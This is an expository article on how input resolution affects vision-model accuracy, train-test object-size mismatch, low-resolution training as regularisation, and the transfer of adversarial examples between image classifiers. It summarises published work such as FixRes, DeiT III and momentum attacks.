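# Input resolution and adversarial transferability in vision models

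## Resolution, adversarial examples and transfer between models

Input resolution is the height and width, in pixels, of the image that a computer vision model receives after cropping and resizing. For image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a class such as "horse" or "teapot", the usual choice is 224×224. Resolution affects how accurate the model is, how much computation it needs and how well it recognizes objects of unfamiliar size. It also bears on the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many adversarial examples also fool models that were not used to make them, a property called adversarial transferability. Researchers have studied resolution and transferability at length, but mostly separately. There is little direct evidence on whether training a model at low resolution,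 or at several resolutions, makes the adversarial examples computed on it fool other models more often.

### How an image becomes an input

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A camera file has millions of pixels, but a classifier usually takes a small square grid, so software has to crop and shrink the picture first. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard routine. During training, the software picks a rectangle of random size and position, so the model sees a slightly different view of the picture each time. During testing, it takes a central square. It then resizes either region to a fixed grid by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. Objects shrink or grow with the region. If a horse spans 600 pixels of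 a photograph 1,200 pixels wide, and the input includes the full width, the horse will be 112 pixels wide at 224×224 and 80 pixels wide at 160×160.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the grid, and each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of filter responses. The filters stay the same size whatever the size of the image, so many convolutional networks accept several resolutions and produce larger or smaller maps. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, reduces each side of the image by a factor of 32. Its last map is 2×2 for a 64×64 image, 7×7 at 224×224 and 14×14 at 448×448. A pooling step then averages over all positions of the map, and the final layer classifies the image from those averages. The number of averages is 2,048 at every resolution, but their statistics change. When Touvron and colleagues fed 64×64 images to a ResNet-50 trained at 224×224, the share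 of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the final layer received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

A vision transformer uses tokens instead of such maps. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a token, a vector that the model handles much as a language model handles a word. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. At the common patch size of 16, that is 100 tokens at 160×160 and 196 at 224×224 (the model adds one extra token for classification). Since every token interacts with every other, the larger input has nearly four times as many pairs. The model also learns a position embedding for each place in the patch grid, a vector that marks the patch's location. A model with a 14×14 grid of these has no ready-made set for any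 other grid, so when Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tune a trained model (train it further) at a higher resolution, they interpolate between the learned embeddings.

The table adds the input dimension $d$, the count of numbers in the input: height times width times three.

| Input resolution | Input dimension $d$ | Last ResNet-50 map | Patches at size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 2×2 | 16 |
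| 160×160 | 76,800 | 5×5 | 100 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 7×7 | 196 |
| 448×448 | 602,112 | 14×14 | 784 |

### Four things that "resolution" can mean

"Resolution" can refer to at least four quantities, and enlarging a small image changes some of them but not others. For example, a 32×32 photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour images in ten classes, can be enlarged to 224×224 by interpolation.

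Upsampling increases the pixel count 49-fold, from 1,024 to 50,176, but adds no detail. Interpolation computes the new pixels from the old ones, so a cat's whiskers that were too fine for the original grid stay missing. The apparent object size, meaning the number of pixels the cat spans in the model's input, grows sevenfold. A cat 20 pixels wide becomes 140 pixels wide and spans nearly nine vision transformer patches instead of little more than one. Networks have no built-in way to treat the two cats alike, and a mismatch in object size between training and testing reduces accuracy.

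The fourth quantity is the number of values an attacker can change, which depends on where the attacker intervenes. For the same model and clean image, an attacker who can alter the enlarged image can change 150,528 values, while one who must submit the 32×32 file before it is enlarged can change 3,072.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) ran a similar experiment in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged greyscale images of handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST from 28×28 to 200×200, which raised the input dimension from 784 to 40,000. They then added a little random noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 at the small size and about 31 at the large one, so the length grew roughly in proportion to the image's side length. The typical change per pixel was about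 0.16 at both sizes, and the perturbations looked equally strong. A linear model that tells two digits apart is very different from a deep network trained on photographs, but the experiment is a clean example of the input dimension growing about fiftyfold without the model becoming visibly more fragile.

Content can also vary while the dimension stays nearly the same. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) compares a classifier for MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 numbers) with one for CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers), and the CIFAR-10 classifier is far easier to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found attacks easier at the larger sizes. But shrinking a photograph reduces the pixel count, the detail, the apparent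 object size and the space of possible perturbations all at once, so the trend alone cannot show which of them is responsible.

### Scale space and resized copies

Image analysis has an older tool for removing fine detail while leaving the pixel count alone. A scale space is a family of versions of one image, from fine to coarse, and in the strict sense Gaussian smoothing produces it. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, gives the standard definition for an image $f(x,y)$:

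$$L(x,y;s) = \iint g(\xi,\eta;s)\, f(x-\xi,\,y-\eta)\, d\xi\, d\eta, \qquad g(x,y;s) = \frac{1}{2\pi s}\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2s}$$

Gaussian smoothing replaces each point of an image with a weighted average of the image around it, with weights that follow a bell curve of variance $s$, the scale parameter. At $s=0$ the image is unchanged, and as $s$ grows, details much smaller than $\sqrt{s}$ pixels disappear. Unlike most other blurs, Gaussian smoothing guarantees that the value at a bright peak never rises and the value at a dark trough never falls as the scale increases, so each coarser version is a simplification of the finer ones.

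In a scale space, a 224×224 picture of a cat gets blurrier at each level but stays 224×224, so the cat keeps its width. In a set of resized copies, the cat shrinks, and so do the feature maps or the number of patches. A Gaussian pyramid, as *Pyramid Texture Filtering* (2023) describes it, both blurs and shrinks the image by repeatedly smoothing it and dropping some of the pixels. Lindeberg excludes representations of this kind from his discussion. Shrinking an image without smoothing it enough first can create false structure, such as broad stripes where the original had only fine ones. Gaussian smoothing alone is guaranteed not to create such structure.

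Work on adversarial attacks sometimes uses the term "scale-space" loosely. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) use it to mean one image at several spatial sizes. They train small additions to a frozen model for these sizes.

### Adversarial examples and their budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ such that

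$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $p$ indicates the norm used to measure the change. The budget caps the change to any single number in the image under the L-infinity norm, and the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number) under the L2 norm.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the per-pixel cap by how computers store images. An 8-bit image discards anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Their best-known example changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding. Studies of transfer commonly allow a much larger change, 16/255. Tanay and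 Griffin object that the L-infinity norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change across the whole image, although a viewer would notice the second far more.

The choice of norm matters when comparing resolutions. Changing each of an input's $d$ values by $\epsilon_\infty$ gives a perturbation with L2 length $\epsilon_\infty\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) recommend this scaling for setting budgets in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an L2 length of 3.5 at 32×32, 17.4 at 160×160 and 24.3 at 224×224. An experimenter who keeps the L2 budget fixed while raising the resolution therefore allows less change per pixel.

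To find $x'$, most attacks use the gradient. Training a network involves computing how the loss $J$, a measure of how wrong the output is, responds to each weight. The same computation can give its response to each number in the image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker changes every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For an L2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to length $\epsilon$ instead of taking its sign.

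The iterated version takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ and recomputes the gradient at each. With $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten steps, each number moves by 1.6/255 at a time. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, add a running memory of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

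The attack starts with $x_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long old gradients influence the update, and $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative attack. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale.

Dong and colleagues explain the gain from momentum in terms of overfitting. A single-step attack "underfits" the model under attack because it assumes, too crudely, that the loss is close to linear across the whole perturbation budget. Plain iteration greedily increases the loss at each step and can end at a local maximum specific to that model. In their tests, single-step examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and its successor, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. Plain iteration fooled Inception v3 100% of the time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum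 kept the rate on Inception v3 at 100% and raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%.

Adversarial training uses the same machinery for defence: the model trains on adversarial examples generated as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on gradient-sign examples, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

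$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model performs well despite it. The inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient-sign steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried and more than 64% against attacks prepared without direct access to the model.

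### Surrogates, targets and transfer

An attacker needs a model's parameters to compute its gradients, but often does not have them. The attacker can instead compute the adversarial example on a different model, called the surrogate or source, and use it against the model they want to fool, called the target or victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) lays out a strict setting in which the attacker knows everything about the surrogate and sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack. Adversarial transferability is the degree to which examples made on the surrogate fool targets. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that their examples could fool a network trained on different data.

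How well an attack transfers between models varies widely. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a plain iterative attack on ResNet-50 fools that model on 99.6% of images. The same images fool VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. All the images were resized from 299×299 to 224×224 beforehand, so even a benchmark that doesn't study resolution involves a choice of resolution.

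These percentages are attack success rates, and the denominator differs between papers. Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial images that the target misclassifies by the total number of adversarial images. On an unfiltered set of images, a target that misclassifies 20% without any attack would score about 20% on this measure even if the attack had no effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by using 500 images that every surrogate and target classifies correctly before the attack. The same paper warns that the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 is large enough to overstate transfer, and runs some of its comparisons at 4/255.

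"Transfer" also has an unrelated and much more common meaning. In transfer learning, someone trains a model on one dataset and reuses its weights for another task, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did when they trained on 303 million images and then fine-tuned on smaller benchmarks. In adversarial transfer, an image made to fool one model is given to another, and neither model changes. A researcher can combine the two by fine-tuning a public model at a new resolution and then using it as a surrogate, but a model that is good for one kind of transfer is not necessarily good for the other. Naseer and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, adapted to video better than the other image models they tried, but the adversarial examples they made on it transferred relatively poorly.

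Resolution may affect a model's accuracy, how well it generalises, and how small a perturbation is enough to fool it. It may also affect how well attacks made on that model work on a different one. The effect on transfer needs separate evidence from the effects on the model itself.

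## Apparent object size and the gap between training and test resolution

An image classifier often scores best on images at a somewhat higher resolution than the ones it trained on. Touvron and colleagues traced this to random cropping during training. A training crop usually covers only part of a photograph, so resizing it to 224×224 makes objects appear larger than they do at test time, when the input covers most of the photograph at the same resolution. Raising the test resolution brings objects closer to their size in training, but it also shifts the statistics of the network's internal features, which limits how far raising the resolution helps.

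### Deriving the size ratio

Suppose a square photograph is $L$ pixels wide and contains an object $r$ pixels wide. In training, the software picks a region of side $\sigma L$, where $\sigma$ is at most 1, and resizes it to the input resolution $K_{\text{train}}$. Everything in the region scales by the same factor, so the apparent object size is

$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{K_{\text{train}}}{\sigma L}\, r.$$

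In testing, the software first resizes the whole photograph to side $K_{\text{image}}$ and then cuts out a slightly smaller central square. Cutting leaves the scale alone, so

$$r_{\text{test}} = \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{L}\, r.$$

Dividing one by the other removes both the size of the photograph and the size of the object:

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}.$$

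With the usual settings, the photograph shrinks to 256 pixels before the software cuts out 224, and Touvron and colleagues put this factor at about 1.15. The region's share of the photograph's area, $\sigma^2$, is equally likely to be anything from 8% to 100%, so $\sigma$ runs from $\sigma_- = 0.28$ to $\sigma_+ = 1$. Because the area is uniform, large values of $\sigma$ are more likely than small ones. Its density is $2\sigma/(\sigma_+^2-\sigma_-^2)$, which gives the mean

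$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] = \int_{\sigma_-}^{\sigma_+} \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma_+^2-\sigma_-^2}\, d\sigma = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\sigma_+^3-\sigma_-^3}{\sigma_+^2-\sigma_-^2} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{0.978}{0.922} \approx 0.71.$$

Multiplying by 1.15 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues report as roughly 0.80. An object therefore appears about a fifth smaller, on average, at test time than in training. The ratio varies widely, from 0.32 when the training region is as small as the settings allow to 1.15 when it covers the whole photograph. It is below 1 for about 74% of training crops.

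For example, a horse might be 600 pixels wide in a square photograph 1,200 pixels wide. At test time, the horse is 128 pixels wide in the model's input. A training region with the average side length of 852 pixels makes it 158 pixels wide. The smallest training region, 336 pixels wide, would make it 400 pixels wide, so only part of the horse fits in the input.

Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1.25 cancels an average ratio of 0.80. Enlarging only the intermediate image would be enough, but the central 224-pixel crop would then cut off more of the scene, and perhaps part of the object. Touvron and colleagues also enlarge the crop in proportion, raising the test resolution from 224 to 280 pixels.

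### One network tested at many resolutions

They tested the prediction on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The scores are top-1 accuracies, the percentage of validation images for which the network's first choice is correct. "Fine-tuned" means they retrained the last layers at the test resolution.

| Test resolution | Trained at 128 | Trained at 128, fine-tuned | Trained at 224 | Trained at 224, fine-tuned |
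|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| 128 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| 224 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| 288 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| 384 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 448 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 78.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 trained at 224 is most accurate at a test resolution of 288, close to the predicted 280. Larger test images also reduce its accuracy far less than smaller ones do. Doubling the resolution to 448 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, while reducing it to 128 lowers accuracy by 11.6.

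The statistics of the pooled features help explain the asymmetry. Before pooling, the network sets every negative response to zero, so an average over the map is zero only if the response is zero at every position. Each average covers 49 positions at 224×224 but only four at 64×64, which is why nearly 30% of the averages are zero at the lower resolution. Averages over so few positions are also more extreme, and the share above 2 rises from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448×448 each average covers 196 positions, so fewer are zero and they vary less than in training. Raising the resolution therefore corrects the apparent object size at first but moves the statistics away from their training values, while lowering it makes both worse.

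Small images also contain less detail, which accounts for roughly 3.7 points of the 11.6-point loss at 128 in the table. Even a network trained at 128 scores only 73.3% at that resolution, compared with 77.0% at 224. The other 7.9 points come from using a network at a resolution it was not trained on. This mismatch has a much larger effect at 64×64, where a ResNet-50 trained at that size scores 63.2% and one trained at 224 scores 29.4%.

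A control experiment supports the cropping explanation. Touvron and colleagues replaced the random-size crops with fixed-size crops, so that objects no longer looked larger in training. A network trained at 128 gains 2.4 points when tested at 224 with the standard crops, but loses 1.0 with fixed-size crops. The network trained with fixed-size crops still gained 1.6 points at 160, so some of the benefit of a higher test resolution must have another source, possibly the extra detail. Practitioners accept the mismatch because varied crops reduce overfitting. At 224, the network trained with fixed-size crops reached only 74.6%, against 77.0% with the standard crops.

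Accuracy does not change smoothly with resolution. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test resolution one pixel at a time, accuracy jittered, with drops at multiples of 32, where the last feature map changes size. The largest drop came just after 256. They used only multiples of 32 in their other tests. A comparison between 256 and 260 pixels, for example, could easily measure this artifact instead of a general effect of resolution.

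### Fine-tuning the last layers

Touvron and colleagues' remedy, FixRes, trains the network at a low resolution and then retrains a small part of it at the higher resolution chosen for testing. They retrain the final classification layer and the layer just before pooling, batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance. The retraining uses the original training images but prepares them as in testing, with central crops, so the network adapts to both the new statistics and the new object sizes.

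They first tried a simpler correction, fitting a curve to the distribution of pooled values at each resolution and using it to map the new values back to the old distribution. The fit was almost exact, yet accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the uncorrected network at every resolution they tested. Matching the overall distribution was not enough, probably because individual features shift in different ways.

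After fine-tuning, the network trained at 128 scores 77.1% at 224, slightly above the 77.0% of a network trained at 224 throughout. The saving in training time is modest (124.1 hours against 133.9, normalized to a single GPU), but it is much larger at high resolution. Training at 224 and fine-tuning for 384 takes 151.5 hours and gives 79.0%, while training at 384 from the start takes 348.5 hours and gives 78.2%. The paper's best ResNet-50 without extra training data scores 79.8%. It was also trained at 224, with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix alone reached 78.4% at 224, so changing the resolution accounts for 1.4 points.

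The saving applies only to training. Running a ResNet-50 at 384×384 takes nearly three times as much computation per image as at 224×224, for as long as the model is in use. Some of the benefit needs no fine-tuning. A network trained at 160×160 and tested at 224×224 reaches 77.3% accuracy after 119.7 hours of training, so it is more accurate than the standard recipe and takes less time to train.

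When the test resolution is lower than the training resolution, fine-tuning the last layers recovers only part of the lost accuracy. At 64×64, it raises the accuracy of the network trained at 224 from 29.4% to 41.7%, still more than 20 points below a network trained at 64. Most of the damage must therefore lie in the earlier layers, whose filters were trained on larger objects. A standard ResNet-50 is also much less accurate on 64×64 images, so if it is used as a surrogate at that resolution and its adversarial examples transfer differently, the lost accuracy is a possible cause, as well as the resolution.

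In a 2020 follow-up, Touvron and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks whose larger members already train on larger images. The accuracy of the smallest, B0, rose from 77.6% to 79.3% when the test resolution went from 224 to 320. B7, which trains at 600, gained only 0.1 points, about the variation between two runs of the same training. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that guards against years of tuning on the original validation images, B0 gained 2.3 points and B7 lost 0.3. The method therefore improves small networks but does little or nothing for large ones. It also doesn't fix overfitting, since networks that did relatively badly on the new test set before fine-tuning still did so afterwards.

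The best of these models reached 88.5% on ImageNet, a record in 2020. By 2025 a linear classifier on a frozen general-purpose encoder could reach about 88%, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

### One network for several resolutions

FixRes produces a separate version of the last layers for each test resolution. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a single network trained for five resolutions, so that a phone or robot can switch to smaller images when it needs to save computation. Every training image was resized to 224, 192, 160, 128 and 96 pixels, and the five losses were added together. The resolutions share all convolutional filters and the final layer, but each has its own batch normalization because the feature statistics differ. With MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones,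 separate normalization raised accuracy by 1.7 points at the highest resolution and 2.3 at the lowest, compared with shared normalization.

The table compares the shared network with five separate networks, each trained at one resolution. The shared network did better at the high resolutions and worse at the lowest.

| Resolution | ResNet-18, separate | ResNet-18, shared | ResNet-50, separate | ResNet-50, shared |
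|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| 192 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| 160 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| 128 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| 96 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 70.2 |

According to Wang and colleagues, seeing each image at several sizes reduces overfitting, which should help at every resolution, but it also changes the average object size in training. A 224×224 network learns from objects that are larger on average than those in testing, so adding 96-pixel copies brings the average closer to the test size. With a 96×96 network, adding 224-pixel copies pushes the average even further above the test size. When trained with just these two resolutions, ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points at 224 and lost 0.8 at 96.

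If this account is right, a smaller mismatch should weaken both effects. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising the minimum crop area from 8% to 30% of the photograph. This increased the average training crop from 54% to 65% of the photograph, closer to the 77% that the test crop covers. The gains at high resolutions and the loss at the lowest resolution both shrank, as predicted. The narrower range of crops also made the training images less varied, and overall accuracy fell, so the mismatch was not the only thing that changed. But it is not obvious why less variety alone would shrink both the gains and the loss.

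They recovered the loss at 96×96 by distillation, which means training a network to imitate another set of predictions. In this case, the network learns to match a weighted average of its own predictions at all five resolutions, as well as its predictions at higher resolutions. ResNet-50 then scored 72.7% at 96 and 79.3% at 224, better than the separately trained networks at both resolutions. Combining predictions works because networks make different mistakes at different resolutions. Among the separately trained ResNet-18 networks, the 96×96 network was right on 5.2% of validation images that the 192×192 network got wrong.

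### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

The mismatch still matters for models trained at a single resolution. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) tested eleven public vision transformers on images with up to sixteen times as many patches as in training. Seven became more accurate at about twice the number of patches, which Bruce attributes largely to the effect that Touvron and colleagues found. All eleven became much less accurate at sixteen times the number. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer trained at 224×224, fell from 79.9% at that size to 79.6% at 320, 75.8% at 448 and 41.2% at 896. Accuracy at 896 was only 31.3% when Bruce enlarged the 224-pixel crop, which adds pixels but no detail, instead of resizing the original photograph.

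Transformers have their own version of the statistical shift. In each attention step a token distributes one unit of weight over all the tokens, and an 896×896 image has 3,137 of them where a 224×224 image has 197. The weight spreads thinner, so an important patch gets a smaller share unless its score rises. Bruce counters this without any training by multiplying every attention score by

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln N}{\ln N_{\text{train}}},$$

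where $N$ and $N_{\text{train}}$ are the token counts in testing and training. At 896 pixels this factor is 1.52. It recovered a median of about a third of the lost accuracy on resized photographs, and no model got back to its original score. Three of the eleven models use rotary position embeddings, which compute position from a patch's coordinates and so need no interpolation for a new grid. They lost heavily too, so a position scheme that accepts any image size does not make a model accurate at any size.

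Developers of current general-purpose encoders mostly deal with the problem during training. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe a family of Google DeepMind models that learn from images paired with text, mostly at 256×256. For other resolutions, they take the model from 95% of the way through training, resize its position embeddings and finish training at the new size. The more common approach, fine-tuning the finished model with a low learning rate, did not work well across all model sizes and resolutions. Using only the class names and no ImageNet training, the base-size model classifies 79.1% of ImageNet images correctly at 256×256 and 81.2% at 512×512.

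A variant called NaFlex covers several resolutions with one set of weights. For the last 10% of training, each batch uses one of five limits on the number of patches, from 128 to 1,024, and images roughly keep their proportions instead of being resized to a square. Tschannen and colleagues report that NaFlex works fairly well at sizes between those it trained on but does not extrapolate well beyond them.

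*DINOv3* (2025), which presents a family of encoders trained without labels, cites the work of Touvron and colleagues as the basis for its high-resolution stage. The main training uses 256×256 images. The next 10,000 steps mix large crops of 512 or 768 pixels with small ones of 112 to 336. An added loss keeps the similarities between patches close to those in a reference model. Without it, performance drops significantly on tasks that label every pixel. After this stage, accuracy on ImageNet is slightly higher and changes little with resolution. On ObjectNet, a harder test with objects in unusual positions, accuracy falls slightly at low resolutions and rises at high ones, much as in the shared networks of Wang and colleagues. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a new architecture in a similar way, first at 256 pixels and then for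 50,000 steps at four sizes up to 768.

Models that answer questions about images often accept pictures close to their original size. *NativeRes-LLaVA*, the system in *Native Visual Understanding* (2025), turns a 336×336 image into 576 tokens and merges them into 144 before passing them to a language model. Larger images produce more tokens. The number of tokens changes in steps, so, as *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) points out, a small resize can change the token grid as well as the pixels, which makes it hard to tell which of the two altered an answer. Resizing to a fixed size can work better than staying close to the original. In *Falcon Perception* (2026), resizing every image to 1024×1024 beat an adaptive scheme on a benchmark of finding objects in images, even for images that were originally smaller. Since enlargement adds no detail, the gain must come from larger apparent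 objects, a finer patch grid relative to them, or a closer match to the sizes used in training.

Changing the resolution also leaves objects filling a different fraction of the frame in training and test images. The horse in the earlier example fills about 70% of the width of an average training crop but 57% of the test image, even after the test image is enlarged to 280×280. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this fraction separately from that of resolution. They rendered 3,021 objects at five camera distances and asked twelve encoders to find the same object at a different distance. They then cropped both images tightly around the object and enlarged the crops, so that the object filled the frame in each but the distant view stayed blurrier. This reduced DINOv3-L's failure rate from 21.5% to 4.0%. For nine of the twelve encoders, the difference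 in the fraction of the frame accounted for more than 80% of the failures. The exceptions included SigLIP 2, for which the loss of resolution accounted for 56%.

In a second experiment, Meivar and colleagues pasted the same pixels onto grey backgrounds between 256 and 1,536 pixels wide. The cosine similarity between DINOv3-L's outputs for the smallest and largest images fell to 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. This result is harder to interpret, because a larger background also spreads attention over more patches. Their task is also more demanding than classification, because the encoder has to pick out one particular object among thousands rather than just name its class. Even so, a short fine-tuning of DINOv3-L improved its retrieval on a benchmark of real photographs about as much as averaging over several rescaled copies of the query did, so a model can learn at least some tolerance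 to changes in scale.

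## Low-resolution training as regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that reduces overfitting, which happens when a model keeps improving on its training images but stops improving, or gets worse, on new ones. Low-resolution training might have this effect because a small image contains less fine detail for the model to memorise. The best evidence comes from very large vision transformers trained on the same photographs hundreds of times, but even that comparison is imperfect. Training on small or blurred images also affects a model's robustness to noise, fog and other damage to its input, improving it in some cases and reducing it in others.

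### What would count as evidence

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model at 128×128 and another at 224×224, then briefly fine-tunes and tests both at 224×224. The low-resolution copy is more accurate. It may have overfitted less, but the objects in its training crops may also have been closer in size to those in the test images, as in the previous section. And if the researcher gave both copies the same amount of computation, the low-resolution copy made more passes through the training set, because each pass needed less computation.

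The most direct measurement is the gap between the loss on new images and the loss on training images,

$$G = L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}},$$

after the same number of epochs (passes through the training set), with both losses measured at the same resolution and without random crops. A regulariser should shrink $G$ and also lower $L_{\text{new}}$. A smaller gap proves little by itself, because a model that has learned nothing has no gap either.

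Papers rarely report these losses, so readers have to infer the cause from where the benefit appears. Overfitting gets worse with larger models and more passes over the same images, and eases with more data, so a regulariser's benefit should do the same. The mismatch in object size depends on how the software crops the images, so correcting it should not help more after 800 epochs than after 400, or more in a large model than in a small one. In the EfficientNet tests described earlier, the correction helped the smallest network most.

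The benefit of random cropping as a regulariser depends on the amount of data. In *DeiT III*, a training recipe for vision transformers, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) found that their smallest main model lost 0.9 points on ImageNet without the usual crops of widely varying size. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, the same model did better with milder crops (82.1% against 81.6%). Milder crops reduce the size mismatch and cut the labelled object out of the picture less often, and with that much data these advantages outweighed the lost regularisation.

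### The DeiT III experiment

The same paper has the most detailed test of low-resolution training. It covers three transformers, ViT-B (87 million parameters), ViT-L (304 million) and ViT-H (632 million). Each training run used one of four resolutions and lasted 400 or 800 epochs on ImageNet, followed by 20 epochs at 224×224 to adapt the model to the test resolution. ViT-H has patches 14 pixels wide instead of 16, so its training resolutions were multiples of 14 (126, 154, 182 and 224). At 126×126 it processes 81 patches per image, nearly 70% fewer than the 256 at 224×224.

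The first number in each cell is accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, and the second is accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set.

| Model | Epochs | Trained at 128 (ViT-H: 126) | Trained at 160 (154) | Trained at 192 (182) | Trained at 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 400 | 83.2 / 73.2 | 83.3 / 73.4 | 83.5 / 72.8 | 83.1 / 72.6 |
| ViT-B | 800 | 83.5 / 73.4 | 83.6 / 73.5 | 83.8 / 73.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 |
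| ViT-L | 400 | 83.9 / 74.3 | 84.4 / 74.3 | 84.5 / 75.1 | 84.2 / 74.3 |
| ViT-L | 800 | 84.5 / 74.7 | 84.7 / 75.2 | 84.9 / 75.1 | 84.5 / 75.0 |
| ViT-H | 400 | 84.7 / 75.2 | 85.1 / 75.3 | 85.1 / 75.4 | 84.8 / 75.3 |
| ViT-H | 800 | 85.1 / 75.6 | 85.2 / 75.9 | 85.1 / 75.9 | 84.6 / 74.9 |

The evidence that low-resolution training acts as regularisation comes from ViT-H. After 800 epochs, the model trained at resolution 154 scores 85.2%, compared with 84.6% for the model trained at 224. On ImageNet-V2, the scores are 75.9% and 74.9%. The other two lower resolutions also beat 224. Doubling the training length made the 224 model slightly worse on both test sets, while the low-resolution models improved or held steady. The decline at 224 is typical of overfitting, and it occurred even though the longer runs used stronger weight decay and more stochastic depth, which are also forms of regularisation.

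The gain from low-resolution training is smaller for smaller models. *DeiT III* gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between runs of its ViT-B baseline, and about 0.2 on ImageNet-V2, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14, or 0.28 on ImageNet-V2. After 800 epochs, the best low-resolution ViT-B leads by 0.1 points, which is within the noise, and the best ViT-L leads by 0.4. The 0.6-point lead for ViT-H is well outside the noise, as long as ViT-H varies no more between runs than ViT-B does.

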